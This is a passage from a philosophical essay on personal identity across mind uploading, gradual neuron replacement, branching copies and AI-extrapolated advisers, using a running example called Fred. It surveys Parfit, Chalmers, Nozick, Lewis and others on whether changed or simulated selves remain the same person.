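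Coarser stages would not avoid the problem. A model could be rough enough to show how Fred's opinions would follow from one another without reproducing anything he feels, but it would then fit thousands of other people equally well. A series of such models would show how people like Fred tend to change, but no particular person would have gone through the changes. A nonperson predicate would not help either, because if it correctly classified every stage as not a person, there would be no person for Fred to continue as.

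Another possibility is to run one simulated Fred for the full fifty years, treat him well and never switch him off. Much of the worry about mind crime concerns people whom an AI creates and then deletes, but in a single unbroken life each stage becomes the next, so no one is deleted. It would still be questionable whether it is right to create such a person and make him live through fifty years for someone else's benefit. And if the AI needed to measure how much the result depended on luck, it would have a reason to run many Freds and compare them, and it would then be deleting people unless it kept them all.

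The living Fred could also do the growing himself, using the AI's forecast as a guide and going through the stages in his own life. This requires no simulated people, but it takes fifty years, so it cannot help anyone who needs an answer now. CEV avoids the conflict because an adviser does not need to be a distant instance of anyone.

### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Goertzel's conditions apply to a mind that is changing, but a person might also keep the same mind and gradually change what it runs on. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers describes tiny devices that attach to individual neurons, learn how they behave and replace them one at a time, until a computer performs all the brain's functions.

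His example is Dave, who starts with a biological brain. Each month for 100 months, a silicon circuit that does exactly the same job replaces another 1 per cent of it. After one month, Dave is presumably still Dave, and each month after that he seems to be the same person as the month before. Identity is transitive, so the Dave of the hundredth month, who has no biological brain left, is the original Dave. If someone rejects one of the steps, the steps can be made smaller, down to a single neuron, and that person would eventually have to say that replacing one neuron can kill someone. We lose neurons in everyday life and do not think this kills us.

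Chalmers uses the same process to argue that the upload would be conscious. Dave's consciousness could vanish suddenly, fade away or continue. Chalmers finds it implausible that replacing one neuron could end his consciousness, or that Dave would go on saying everything seemed normal while his experience shrank to almost nothing. He concludes that Dave's consciousness would probably continue. If Dave is awake the whole time, he could then have one unbroken stream of consciousness, which Chalmers regards as very strong evidence that Dave survives.

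The process could also go faster. If Dave survives when it takes years, it is difficult to see why he wouldn't survive when it takes hours, minutes or seconds. At the limit, the whole brain is replaced at once. Chalmers is unsure but leans towards thinking that Dave survives even this. Chalmers would still choose gradual uploading for himself, as the safest kind. He thinks a pessimist's best reply is that the partly replaced brains transmit Dave's identity, so Dave doesn't survive without them.

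*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (Weir, 2024) uses Lego to illustrate a gap in the argument about Dave. Weir thinks he could survive having 1 per cent of his brain replaced with a Lego brick, since otherwise fairly common head injuries might be killing people without anyone knowing. It doesn't follow that he could survive with a brain made entirely of Lego. Silicon circuits, unlike Lego, would do the work of the missing neurons, but Weir replies that this helps only if doing the same work is enough to preserve a person, which is what Chalmers was trying to show.

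Weir also discusses two objections by Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider. The first is that Dave's family would be convinced by any replica they couldn't tell from him, so their acceptance of the upload proves little. The second is that there could be conscious experience at every moment of the process even if it was Dave's at the start and somebody else's at the end.

The Lego objection presents Chalmers with a dilemma. If Dave survives because the new parts do the same work as the old ones, then replacing them all at once should be just as good as replacing them gradually. If gradual replacement does matter, there needs to be an explanation of why.

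### Does slow replacement differ from copying?

Wiley and Koene (2016) argue in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* that speed does not matter. They are responding to the view that you would survive gradual replacement, but would die if someone destroyed your brain while scanning it and built an artificial one from the scan. To keep the comparison fair, they assume that both procedures work perfectly and produce artificial brains that are identical down to the atom.

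They connect gradual replacement and scan-and-copy through instant replacement, in which artificial neurons settle next to the natural ones, learn their behaviour, and all take over together when someone flips a switch. Each artificial neuron is roughly 10 to 100 microns from the one it replaces, and over a whole brain these distances add up to hundreds or thousands of kilometres. Instant replacement therefore also involves a change of location, even though it seems to leave you where you were, while a scanned copy may be on the other side of the room.

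Wiley and Koene conclude that scanning and copying a brain is equivalent to replacing it instantly. If the distance between the original and the copy mattered, there would have to be either a point at which one more micron turned survival into death, or a gradual blend in which a copy a few metres away was partly you and partly somebody new. They find both ideas absurd, especially as the finished brains are identical.

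Wiley and Koene then make the same argument about time. Gradual replacement is already quick, since finishing in 100 days would mean replacing about 10,000 neurons a second, and finishing in one day about a million. If speed mattered, there would again have to be either a fatal speed or a range of speeds that left you partly yourself. No test on the finished brain could detect the difference, so they think it simpler to suppose that there isn't one. If instant replacement is equivalent to both gradual replacement and copying, you would survive either both or neither. Wiley and Koene think you would survive both, though their argument equally allows the conclusion that you would survive neither.

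The argument resembles the puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but a single grain is not a heap. Wiley and Koene reply that everyone agrees from the start that the two ends differ in the puzzle, whereas that is the point in dispute here. This is a fair answer to a critic who simply assumes that copying kills, but it gives no reason to think that copying doesn't, so their case depends mostly on their appeal to simplicity.

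In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber replies that speed matters for ordinary objects. If mechanics replace your car's worn parts over the years, you still have your old car. If they throw away every part in one day and assemble the same model from new ones, you have a new car, even if nobody can tell by looking.

Weber's explanation is that a lasting object helps to cause its own later states, which philosophers call immanent causation. A new part has to work inside the object for a while before its contribution counts as the object's own. Weber imagines an object with 100 parts, in which a new part becomes an old one after three units of time. If someone replaces r parts in each unit of time, then 3r of them are still new at any moment once the process is under way, and the share of old parts is

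1 − 3r/100.

Replacing one of the 100 parts at a time keeps the old parts' share in producing the next state at 0.97. The share falls to 0.85 with five at a time, 0.70 with ten, and zero with all 100. By this standard, gradual replacement leaves you with one brain that slowly turns from biological tissue into silicon, while instant replacement and copying both destroy your brain and provide another.

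The share of old parts falls steadily as the transformation speeds up, so the question remains of how large a share is enough. Weber accepts this. Perhaps you survive fully above some threshold and there are borderline cases below it, as there are for cars. Borderline survival seems impossible from the inside, because we cannot imagine having an experience that is only partly ours. Weber thinks this is a limit of our imagination and does not show that such cases are impossible.

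A person who accepts Parfit's wide criterion can grant all this about cars and remain unpersuaded by Weber's argument, because if a reliable scan is enough, the history of the parts makes no difference. The argument depends on the narrower view, on which you survive only if the same brain, or whatever it has gradually become, goes on supporting your mind. Some animalists could also prefer gradual replacement, because the rest of the organism stays alive while the brain changes. Weber claims only that it is reasonable to prefer the gradual method, and does not claim to have proved that copying kills.

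Goertzel's conditions put him closer to Wiley and Koene. A perfect copy of Fred would have the same graph as Fred, so it would be a close instance even if a machine built it in a second. The conditions require gradual steps only when Fred's mind is changing. This fits Goertzel's belief that a mind is a set of patterns, which is close to the assumption that Goldwater thinks uploading depends on.

A judge therefore has to assess changes to the brain and the mind separately. An AI could spend twenty years replacing Fred's neurons one by one, then on the last evening overwrite his opinions with the ones it predicts he would hold after another fifty years. Fred's brain would have changed gradually enough to satisfy Weber, but his mind would have changed abruptly.

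### Turning gradually into someone else

Small steps can also lead to an entirely different person. In Parfit's Combined Spectrum, the cases run from you to a copy of Greta Garbo. Wiley and Koene describe this spectrum, but their reply about the heap would not work for it, because hardly anyone disputes that the two ends are different people.

Parfit's cases are alternatives that each start with you, and at most one of them happens. If scientists performed only the operation at the far end, the cases in between would be hypothetical and Goertzel's conditions would fail. But if a surgeon took Fred through the whole spectrum over fifty years, changing him a little each day, every stage would occur. The mismatch from one day to the next would be tiny, and Fred would always keep far more than half of the previous day's memories and traits. The woman at the end would be a distant instance of Fred.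 On the wide version of Parfit's criterion, she would also be psychologically continuous with him, even if she had none of his memories, beliefs or plans.

Goertzel's condition of continuity of self need not prevent this. It requires only that a mind make sense of its recent past and near future, and a patient who knew the surgeon's timetable could do that every day. Her apparent memories of a childhood in Stockholm would make this harder, because an honest account of the past month would have to include the surgeon putting them there. She could still meet the condition if she knew this and took it into account. To rule her out as Fred's continuer, a judge would have to consider where the changes came from or how little of Fred was left.

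### Weir's dilemma

Transhumanists hope that technology will let people overcome ageing, death and the limits of human ability. The most ambitious want to become posthumans, with artificial brains and minds far beyond ours. Weir's main argument is that their reasons for thinking this desirable are incompatible with their reasons for thinking it possible.

Transhumanists want to become posthuman so that they can escape death and enjoy what comes afterwards. According to Weir, this makes sense if identity is a deep, all-or-nothing matter that may require something like a soul, as most people initially assume. But when transhumanists explain why the posthuman would be them, they usually say that a person is a pattern of memories, values and dispositions, which the technology would preserve. On that view, whether the later person is you depends partly on how much similarity we decide to require.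 Weir agrees with Parfit that nothing very important can depend on such a decision.

Some philosophers reject this last step. Ernest Sosa imagines someone who values cubes and then learns that cubes are just solids with six square faces. This person should start valuing such solids and has no reason to stop valuing cubes. Weir answers with someone who values amethyst because it is supposed to prevent drunkenness, and who then learns that it is only violet quartz. It would be sensible for that person to value amethyst less. Which comparison is better depends on why people value survival. It is not obvious that most people value it because they believe in anything like a soul, but those who do would have reason to reconsider how much it matters to them.

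Weir thinks that transhumanists who keep the deep view of identity could not find another reason to believe that people survive the process, even with the help of a superintelligent AI. If identity is something over and above all the physical and psychological facts, then applying more computing power to those facts will not reveal it. The safest course would then be to change as little as possible. Someone who adopts the pattern view and cares about the pattern has a reason to do the same, because large changes destroy more of it. Weir concludes that transhumanists should settle for more modest enhancements on either view. Goertzel would allow any amount of change, as long as the person could follow each step.

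Weir discusses Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia", which is signed "Your Possible Future Self". The letter's writer describes a wonderful life and urges the reader to bring it about, so that they will be the same person. An extrapolated self could honestly sign a letter of advice in the same way. But a designer who wanted the extrapolated self to take the reader's place would face something like Weir's dilemma. The designer might use the pattern view to argue that the extrapolated self is the reader, but then could not assume that being the same person matters as deeply as the reader supposes.

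### Where Parfit and Goertzel disagree

| | Parfit | Goertzel |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Normal, reliable or any cause, depending on the version | No separate test of the cause, though the stages must be real |
| Speed | No limit, provided that enough direct links hold from each day to the next | Slow enough for the mind to follow the change |
| Realised stages | Necessary for continuity when the two ends share too few direct links | Necessary unless the two minds closely match |
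| Self-understanding | Not required | Required at every step |
| Degree | Connectedness comes in degrees; half the usual number of daily links is enough for a strong connection | Mismatch comes in degrees; no threshold for a close match |

Parfit's wide criterion and Goertzel's conditions give different answers in Goertzel's own example. Suppose Fred asks to become 1,000 times more intelligent, and a reliable method makes the change overnight. In the morning he still has 9,000 of his 10,000 memories, beliefs, intentions and traits. Parfit's wide criterion requires only 5,000, so Fred has survived. On Goertzel's conditions he probably has not, because almost every thought now leads to different thoughts than it did before, and he slept through any intermediate stages.

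Parfit's answer seems better for many purposes. Fred remembers his promises and loves his children, and it would be strange to tell them that their father died in the night. But Goertzel's condition does identify something Fred lacked when he agreed to the change, which was the ability to understand what he would become.

Goertzel and Parfit also disagree about Christiano's deliberator, if the AI actually runs the centuries of thought. As long as the person can follow each change, Goertzel would count whoever delivers the verdict as a distant instance of the person in the original brain record. Parfit would still give the original person much less reason to care about whoever delivers it, because nearly all the direct links between them would be gone.

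## When there are several candidates

Fred is usually still alive while the AI works out what he would want. So even if the computer runs a person, that person is at best one of two candidates for being Fred's continuer. The other is the living man, who still has Fred's body and marriage. Philosophers call it branching when one person has two or more candidate continuers at the same time.

The man and the model can't both be numerically identical to Fred. If the man is Fred and Fred is the model, then the man is the model. But they are two people. Parfit imagines pinching himself on Earth while his Replica is on Mars, and the Replica feels nothing.

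In fission, one person divides into two, and neither can claim to be the original because he was there first, as the living man might claim to be Fred. Parfit imagines that he is one of three identical triplets, and that surgeons transplant half of his brain into each of his brothers' bodies. He assumes that either half could function as well as the whole brain. Both people wake up with his memories and character. If only one transplant had worked, he would have survived as that person, so it is hard to see why he wouldn't survive when both work. Yet he can't be both of them, and nothing makes him one rather than the other.

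### What matters can divide

Parfit (1993) argues that identity is not what matters in survival. If a person divided into two people, he could not be identical with both, but his relation to each would contain everything that matters. Parfit thinks the best description is that neither of them is the original person, but he regards this as a choice of words. Similarly, one could know everything that happened when the French Socialist Party split in 1881 without deciding which of the new parties, if either, was the old one.

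Suppose a scanner records Fred's brain this morning without harming it, and the computer starts a model from the record. If any reliable cause will do, Fred as he was this morning has Relation R, Parfit's name for what matters in survival, to both the man and the model, so both are continuers. But Parfit's Psychological Criterion rules out branching, so on its wide version the man who climbs off the table is no longer strictly Fred, although nobody has altered his brain. The narrow version avoids this because only the man's continuity has its normal cause. Parfit can accept the result because he doesn't think the strict answer matters, but a court deciding who owned Fred's house would find it harder to accept.

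### The closest continuer

Robert Nozick's 1981 theory keeps identity and decides who has it by comparing the candidates. As Cooper explains in *Nozick, Parfit, and Platonic Glasses* (2008), a later thing is the same as an earlier one if it is the earlier one's closest continuer, measured on whatever dimensions matter for that kind of thing. (Nozick's "continuer" is looser than the term used here, since a candidate can be a continuer in his sense and still not be the same thing, because another candidate is closer.) Sailors might replace a ship's planks one by one while somebody ashore rebuilds the ship from the old planks. If material and structure count equally, the two ships are equally close to the original, so neither is the same ship.

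A healthy Fred should beat his model easily, because he has the body and will usually have changed less. But suppose that he develops dementia. On an invented scale from 0 to 1, he scores 1 for body and 0.2 for psychology, while the model scores 0 and 0.7. If the body's share of the weight is w, their totals are

man: w + 0.2(1 − w)  model: 0.7(1 − w).

The man is closer only if w, the weight on the body, is more than a third. If w were lower, Fred would now be the model, even while his wife was visiting the man in hospital.

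According to Cooper, Nozick thinks that people largely set these weights for themselves. That is awkward when there are two candidates, because the model may care mostly about ideas and the man about his body. Each could then honestly give weights by which he is the one who counts as Fred. A judge would do better to use the weights Fred had before the scan.

### Whether a rival should make a difference

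Suppose Fred dies on Monday and the model is the only candidate left. On Nozick's theory, Fred survives as the model if it is close enough to him. But if a technician in another city had started an identical model on Sunday, the two would tie and Fred would be dead, even though nothing about the first model would be different. Baber (2015), in *Occasional Identity or Occasional Reference?*, raises this objection with an amoeba that divides, leaving one half on a slide and the other in a pond. Whether the amoeba survives on the slide should not depend on whether another is in the pond, though Baber adds that our intuitions about this are not decisive.

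Michael Cerullo, who defends a different theory, asks about a rival in storage, which in his example is half a brain in a freezer. In Fred's case, it could be an unopened file. If that file counts as a rival, it could prevent Fred's survival without anyone ever running it. If it doesn't count, opening it later might end his existence.

Nozick accepts that identity depends on whether there are rival candidates. He thinks identity over time always partly involves comparing candidates, for ships as well as people. *The Closest Continuer View Revisited* (Slors 2004) defends this as a serious metaphysical theory, in which facts outside a person help settle who that person is. Nozick also replies that a tie is not as bad as death. Fred can look at the two models through what Nozick calls "Platonic glasses", as the nearest thing to his own survival that the world offers, and can care about both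 as he cares about himself. Nozick admits that this involves "an unrealistic overestimate of actuality".

Parfit, whom Cooper quotes, replies that this is wishful thinking. It may be sensible for Nozick to encourage the belief in himself if it makes him happier, but it is still irrational. Cooper defends Nozick by appealing to Nozick's later account of rational belief, in which a belief's rationality depends on what it symbolises for the person who holds it as well as on how credible it is. That might justify Fred's attitude, but it would not help a judge decide whether the models' claim is true. Nozick's reply also concedes a good deal to Parfit, because if a tie takes away Fred's identity but leaves him with what he should care about, then identity was not what he should have cared about.

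### Two people all along

In 1976 the philosopher David Lewis tried to show that identity and Relation R both matter, because whenever one holds, so does the other. He thought of a person as a long series of brief stages, much as a road is a series of stretches. Two roads can share a stretch before they fork. On this view, there were two people even before fission. They shared every stage up to the split, and we counted them as one because nobody could have told them apart.

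In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit objects that this makes someone two people only because of what will happen later. It is like saying that East and West Germany were already different nations before 1945. His main objection concerns a case where one of the two dies soon after the split. The shared stage has Relation R to a long future life, but that life belongs to "the wrong person".

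Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, replies that before the split neither person could have wished for his own survival in particular. They share each thought, and one thought can't be one person's selfish wish and also the other's. They can wish "Let at least one of us survive", and this comes true. Lewis tests the idea with a kind of insurance from Justin Leiber's novel *Beyond Rejection*. A company records your mind from time to time, and if you die in an accident, it plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. Lewis thinks that if this would satisfy you, your main wish is the plural one.

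A scan of Fred could serve as such a recording. But the two people separate at the moment of recording, so Lewis's reply works only up to then. From the next day, the man's thoughts are his alone. If he falls ill, he can wish to go on living himself, and the model's existence can't fulfill that wish. So the insurance could satisfy Fred completely when he buys it, yet give him little comfort if he is dying a month later.

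### Branching identity

Cerullo thinks one person can continue as two, as does Keith Wiley, whose paper with Koene compared copying with gradual replacement. Cerullo's rule is that consciousness continues in any being with at least half of the original's psychological structure, however many such beings there are. He bases the figure on two kinds of medical case. People can survive the loss of one hemisphere of the brain, and he believes a patient continues as two conscious selves when surgeons cut most of the connections between the hemispheres to treat epilepsy. On the invented figures used earlier, the model that jumps fifty years ahead would fail this test too.

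In his main argument, Cerullo imagines that the neuron-replacing devices Chalmers describes repeatedly switch control back to Fred's neurons, with each switch taking 30 milliseconds or less, which is too short for a conscious experience. If only the biological brain could carry Fred's identity, a new person would appear in the middle of an experience, with no effect on anything Fred said or did. Cerullo finds this absurd. However, a new person with all of Fred's memories would presumably feel as if he had been there the whole time, so it is unclear what he should be expected to notice.

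Wiley (2023), in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, treats identity as a one-way relation from a later person back to an earlier one. The man and the model can both truly say "I was Fred" without either being the other. Wiley compares the split to a cell dividing, which leaves two cells and no original.

A common objection is that Fred would obviously stay where he was, looking out through his own eyes. Wiley suggests giving the man a virtual-reality headset, so that halfway through the scan he seems to jump to another room, while the model wakes in a replica of the room with the scanner. The model would then have the unbroken experience and the man would have the sudden change, but this would hardly make the man the copy. So an unbroken view of the room is poor evidence of identity. In an earlier article, *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity* (Wiley,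 2019), he bases identity on a person's present memories rather than an unbroken stream of experience.

None of this rules out the idea that the man is Fred because he has Fred's brain. Wiley rejects that idea because he thinks a person is a pattern, like Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, which is one work however many scores exist. His view gives only limited support to the claim that an extrapolated self is Fred, because he accepts that two copies become different patterns as soon as their experiences differ. After years of study, the model would share a past with Fred but would no longer have the same pattern as the living man.

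To get this result, Wiley has to call "Who will I become?" a nonsense question, but Fred needs an answer to it before he agrees to anything. Wiley suggests asking instead whether any future person will feel that they survived as you, but a mere Replica would feel that too. He also says that people who don't want to leave a disappointed man behind on the table should choose a procedure that destroys the original brain, and Cerullo recommends this for extending life. Destroying the original would make no sense in CEV, because the man on the table is one of the people the AI is supposed to help.

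*Replication Ethics* (Kent 2019) gives a reason not to treat branching identity as settled. Before anyone knew about DNA, people might reasonably have thought that a child's father was whoever took on the role and was accepted in it. Genetics then revealed a further fact that many people care about. Kent can imagine discoveries about consciousness that would support allowing each person only one successor, even when several candidates function identically.

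### One man and two models

Suppose Fred is 40 and got married at 30. The AI has a scan of his brain from his twentieth birthday and another from this morning. It starts a model from each, and by lunchtime each has lived through twenty simulated years of study, day by day. Call the first model Early and the second Late. Late remembers the wedding, while Early has never met Fred's wife. Assume both are people and that a scan is a good enough cause.

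At the rate of change used earlier, a person keeps about 4,800 of 10,000 features over twenty years. Late therefore has about 4,800 direct links to Fred as he was this morning. Early has none, because he branched off long before. Early and Fred share many memories, but, as with the Cindys, Parfit doesn't count a chain that runs back in time and then forward. But *Fission, sameness, and survival* argues that Parfit's own definitions allow Relation R to hold across branches.

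| | While Fred lives | If Fred dies this evening |
|---|---|---|
| Identity is not what matters | Fred and Late both have what matters to this morning's Fred; Early has it only for the twenty-year-old | No relation changes; Late lacks only what happened to Fred today |
| Closest continuer | Fred | Late, if a mind without the body is close enough |
| Shared stages | Three people; all shared Fred's first 20 years, and Fred and Late shared the next 20 | One of the three has died; this morning's wish that at least one should survive comes true |
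| Branching identity | Fred and Late were both Fred this morning; Early was Fred until he was 20 | Nobody's claim changes |

All four theories favour Late over Early as a continuer of the Fred who exists now. The closest-continuer theory is the only one on which Late becomes Fred because the living man has died. On Parfit's view, the date of Fred's death matters instead because the model would lack his last thirty years if he lived to 70, and the old man would then have much less reason to think that what he cared about would go on.

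The case is also a problem for Nozick. After Fred's death, Late is the closest continuer of the man of 40. But Early has about 4,800 links to the twenty-year-old, while Late, whose path from him is forty years long, has only about 2,300. If a judge compares both models directly with the twenty-year-old, Early is his closest continuer. The twenty-year-old and the man of 40 were the same person, so he can't have survived as Early when judged from age 20 and as Late when judged from age 40. A judge could avoid the contradiction by comparing whole lives instead of two moments, which would probably favour Late, since Fred's actual life led to him.

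### A parliament of one person's selves

An AI could run far more than two models. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson proposed simulating versions of one person from different starting times and along different paths of development. Some of these versions would vote and trade with one another in a parliament. Muehlhauser and Williamson took the idea of a parliament from Bostrom and used it to answer the philosopher David Sobel's objections to theories of this kind.

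Trading votes lets strong preferences count for more. A version of Fred who became a father might give up his vote on where to live in return for support on his children's education. But the outcome can depend on the procedure as well as on what the members want. Suppose one member of the parliament ranks hunting above farming and farming above town life, another prefers farming, then town life, then hunting, and a third prefers town life, then hunting, then farming. Hunting then beats farming, farming beats town life, and town life beats hunting, each by two votes to one. Each member's ranking is consistent, but every option loses to another, so the outcome depends on the deals members make or the order of the votes.

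Muehlhauser and Williamson point out other problems. If most of the lives Fred could have led would drive him insane, choosing members at random would produce "a vote by the mad". No member would have lived all the lives being compared. Accurate simulations might also be people, in which case the AI would have duties to them after the vote.

The parliament's members might be Fred's continuers, but the parliament itself doesn't seem to be one, because each member has separate memories and a separate stream of experience, and voting doesn't join these into one mind. Parfit considers a similar suggestion about division, that the two resulting people together make up the original person, as the Pope's three crowns make up one crown. If the two fought a duel, there would apparently be three people fighting, one on each side and one on both. He rejects the idea because the third person would have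 no mental life of his own. Lewis and Wiley could say that every member shares some of Fred's past, but Fred would then still have many continuers rather than a single collective one. The parliament might be Fred's continuer if its members pooled their memories so completely that they began to think as one person.

This is no objection to using the parliament as Muehlhauser and Williamson proposed, as a way for an AI to find out what someone values. A varied group may well be better at that than any single version of the person. But the parliament would be an odd successor. If Fred died and it took over his affairs, members extrapolated from his twenties could form a majority and outvote Late on how to treat a wife whom only Late remembers. Designers who wanted someone to carry on Fred's life would have to let Late decide, with the others advising him.

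## Whether changed values are growth or substitution

Late, the model that starts from this morning's scan, remembers Fred's wedding. After twenty years of simulated study, he might still remember it perfectly but no longer care what happens to Fred's wife. Counting memories and traits would hardly reveal this change. Suppose 500 of Fred's 10,000 features are things he values. If an AI overwrote all 500 tonight, the man who woke up tomorrow would still share 9,500 features with today's Fred, and Parfit requires only 5,000.

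Yet people's values often change without anyone suspecting a replacement. When a man who has lived for money becomes a father and starts turning down overtime, his friends say he has grown up. They would be alarmed if he came home from a clinic with the same new priorities and no idea why he had them. New values count as growth if they are still the person's own, in some sense that needs explaining, and as substitution if somebody or something has replaced the person's values with others. The difference matters even when nobody doubts that Fred is alive, and even when his extrapolated self only gives advice.

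### The idealised adviser

Philosophers appealed to what an improved version of a person would want long before anyone proposed that an AI do so. In 1874 Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that a man's future good is what he would now desire if he could accurately foresee the consequences of everything he might do. A simple version of this idea has trouble with some everyday cases. Someone who wants to see a film has a good reason to look up when it starts, but her fully informed self would have no reason to, because she would already know.

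In 1986 Peter Railton avoided the problem by making the improved self an adviser. On his account, Fred's good depends on what an informed Fred would want the actual Fred to want. The informed Fred knows the actual Fred's situation fully and vividly, and reasons without error. He has no use for the film times, but he would want the actual Fred to look them up.

Connie Rosati, who called such accounts "Ideal Advisor" theories, argued in 1995 that the adviser might have no authority over the person he advises. To be fully informed about the lives Fred could lead, the adviser must know what each would be like from the inside. A timid man and a reckless one experience the same hunt very differently, and it is hard to see how one person could fully grasp both experiences while keeping a temperament of his own. The adviser would need capacities, and perhaps a character, that Fred lacks, so Fred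 could ask why he should care what this person wants. The adviser's greater knowledge doesn't answer that question, since a stranger might also know more than Fred. Replying that the adviser is Fred doesn't help much either, because the alterations put that in doubt.

Some of Rosati's critics reply that a good enough memory would let one person appreciate many points of view, and that people often welcome the way learning changes their desires. Her argument does seem weak when the adviser only has better facts. If Fred is about to drink bleach that he thinks is water, the adviser who warns him wants the same thing Fred wants, a drink of water. The argument is much stronger when the information has changed what the adviser cares about.

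### Better off dead

David Sobel raised different objections in 1994. One is that there are too many advisers, since an informed Fred of 40 and an informed Fred of 41 may disagree. Muehlhauser and Williamson proposed their parliament of selves partly to deal with this.

Sobel also doubts that any adviser could learn enough about lives he has not led. He thinks that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make it impossible to approach another with an open mind. The best method he can find uses amnesia. The informed Fred lives as a monk, forgets it, lives as a soldier, forgets that, and continues through other lives before regaining all his memories. But suddenly remembering a monk's life alongside a soldier's is very unlike having been a monk, so he may still be unable to judge the monk's life. The procedure might also drive him mad. Stipulating that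 he stays sane may not help, because a mind that came through unharmed might be too unlike Fred's to advise him.

These difficulties are worst for a philosopher who wants the adviser's verdict to define what is good for Fred, because a definition must never give wrong answers. Muehlhauser and Williamson pointed out in 2013 that an AI needs only a good estimate. Stephen Campbell, defending a theory of well-being against Sobel, likewise thought a ranking of lives could be accurate without being perfectly precise. He noted that people have the same trouble ranking flavours of ice cream.

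Sobel's last objection is harder to answer. An adviser who has known an existence far better than any human life may see Fred the way Fred would see himself after an accident that destroyed most of his mind. Many people say they would rather die than live like that, and the adviser might sincerely think the same about Fred's present life, even though Fred enjoys it. Muehlhauser and Williamson admitted that their parliament did not clearly help with this objection.

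Yudkowsky, commenting on their post, suspected that the adviser would be making a familiar human mistake. People judge outcomes by comparison with their own position, and typically feel a loss 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as a gain of the same size. If, to use invented numbers, Fred's life is worth 10, the adviser's 100 and death 0, then going from the adviser's life to Fred's is a loss of 90, which feels like at least 180. If the adviser thinks of death as feeling nothing, death seems preferable to Fred's life. But Fred's life is still 10 points better than death, and raising it to 15 would be a gain.

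Yudkowsky argued that an AI would have to correct this anyway. Judgments that depend on one's position are inconsistent, and experimenters can use them to get people to make circular choices, so an AI would have to convert them into judgments about outcomes before it could extract a coherent set of wishes from anyone. It would then give the corrected version of Fred an accurate model of the actual Fred. The corrected Fred could use this model to predict how pleased the actual Fred would be by a modest improvement, rather than imagining how he himself would feel in Fred's place.

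This works if the adviser still values what Fred's life contains and is only dismayed by the drop, but not if his standards have changed. If hunting, gossip and marriage now seem to him about as worthwhile as counting pebbles, he will rate Fred's life poorly even without any comparison. The AI could keep adjusting the adviser until his advice was acceptable, but each adjustment would make him less like anyone Fred could have become by learning and thinking.

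Another participant thought the obvious advice would be to raise Fred to the adviser's level, which must be possible because the AI had already produced the adviser. (Merely predicting what the adviser would say would not have shown this.) Whether being raised would be better for Fred than dying depends on whether he would survive the change. Someone else worried that the advisers might be selfish. They might steer Fred towards whichever life would make him most like them, or decide that he wasn't really them and make his life as amusing as possible. A judge should be especially wary when an adviser recommends that Fred become the adviser, because that adviser has a conflict of interest.

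### Asking the person

Asking whether the person approves is an appealing way to tell growth from substitution, but it is difficult because there are several versions of the person to ask.

Fred as he is today has the great advantage that nobody has yet changed him, but he may be too conservative. Yudkowsky imagines Americans in 1800 looking at the America of 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and might wonder whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led there. He asks, "But should the past have a veto over the future?" He expects something in humanity's future would horrify us however well things went, because even changes that made people better than we are would horrify us.

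A person can also approve today of a change that may not be growth. Barrette's master's thesis, *The Rationality of Self-Revolutions* (2008), describes a Jewish man during the Holocaust who can get his family's passports validated only by convincing the Nazis that he is one of them. He cannot lie convincingly, so he makes himself a real Nazi. He chooses the change freely and for an excellent reason. Afterwards he no longer identifies with his family or his religion, and he hates Jews. Because he consented, the change is a sacrifice, but it is hard to call it growth.

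The philosopher L. A. Paul has described changes that nobody can properly approve in advance. In her best-known example, you have the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have done it tell you that it is wonderful and that no human can understand what it is like. You can't find out without becoming one, and that will change what you care about. Paul calls such experiences transformative, and thinks that having a first child is often one of them. Today's Fred can agree to a transformative experience, but he can't base his decision on knowing what it will be like. To be fully informed about vampires, Railton's adviser would have to have been one, and that might have left him with a vampire's values.

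One could instead wait and ask Fred afterwards. This gives the right answer for many religious and political conversions. Saul, who persecuted Christians, would have been appalled to learn that he was going to become the apostle Paul, but he never wanted to go back. Asking afterwards gives the wrong answer for a person who welcomes an addiction once addicted. Yudkowsky remarked in 2013 that a version of him hooked on heroin would think heroin was a great idea, and that he did not want an extrapolation of his volition to treat this as a reason to give him some. Barrette's convert is equally satisfied with his new opinions.

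Yudkowsky suggested judging the future experiences by his current values. Those values include caring whether his later desires are fulfilled, so the addict's craving would count for something, but less than it does to the addict. This protects him from heroin, but it also gives his current values some of the veto that he had been reluctant to give the people of 1800.

One compromise is to ask for the person's approval at each step. Today's Fred approves of a slightly wiser Fred, who approves of one slightly wiser still, so nobody has to judge a distant stranger. Yudkowsky's climb from the foothills and Christiano's hourly checks both work roughly like this. But today's Fred may still disapprove of the last Fred in the chain, just as Reid's general can't remember being the boy, although the young officer in between could. Approval at every step also doesn't show that the change is growth,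 since an addict may approve of every dose.

Yudkowsky gives a stranger example when he explains why he would not begin by giving everyone an AI that follows only their own volition. A six-month-old baby has no wish to become a human adult, although its genes and parents direct its development towards adulthood. An AI that followed the baby's wishes, and then the wishes of whatever those turned it into, might produce an enormously capable "super-infant" that never developed adult human concerns. This could happen without the AI ever overruling it, and with every stage happy with the next. Yudkowsky thinks that doing this to babies would be following a philosophical principle to a disastrous conclusion, though he admits that a later civilisation might see nothing wrong with it.

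He considers letting humanity decide which kinds of mind are an acceptable starting point, and requiring other minds to grow into one of those first. A six-year-old, for example, would have to reach eighteen before deciding how to change next. This seems sensible for children because we know roughly what they grow into. It helps less with Fred, because a hunter-gatherer who thinks for three hundred years has no normal course of development, and nobody has observed such a case.

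### Influence and manipulation

If approval is unreliable, a judge could look at what caused the change. A person's new values might count as their own as long as nobody manipulated the person into adopting them.

Manipulation is hard to define when there is no agreed truth for the manipulator to depart from. An orator who convinces Fred that two and two make five has led him into a false belief, but if he convinces Fred that honour matters more than comfort, one has to look at how he did it. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) considers the suggestion that persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its message. An orator who could have talked Fred into anything would fail this test, and so would a pattern of flashing lights that rewired his brain. But people's love for their home town is somewhat similar. Fred would have become attached to another village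 if he had grown up there, and few people would conclude that his attachment is not really his own.

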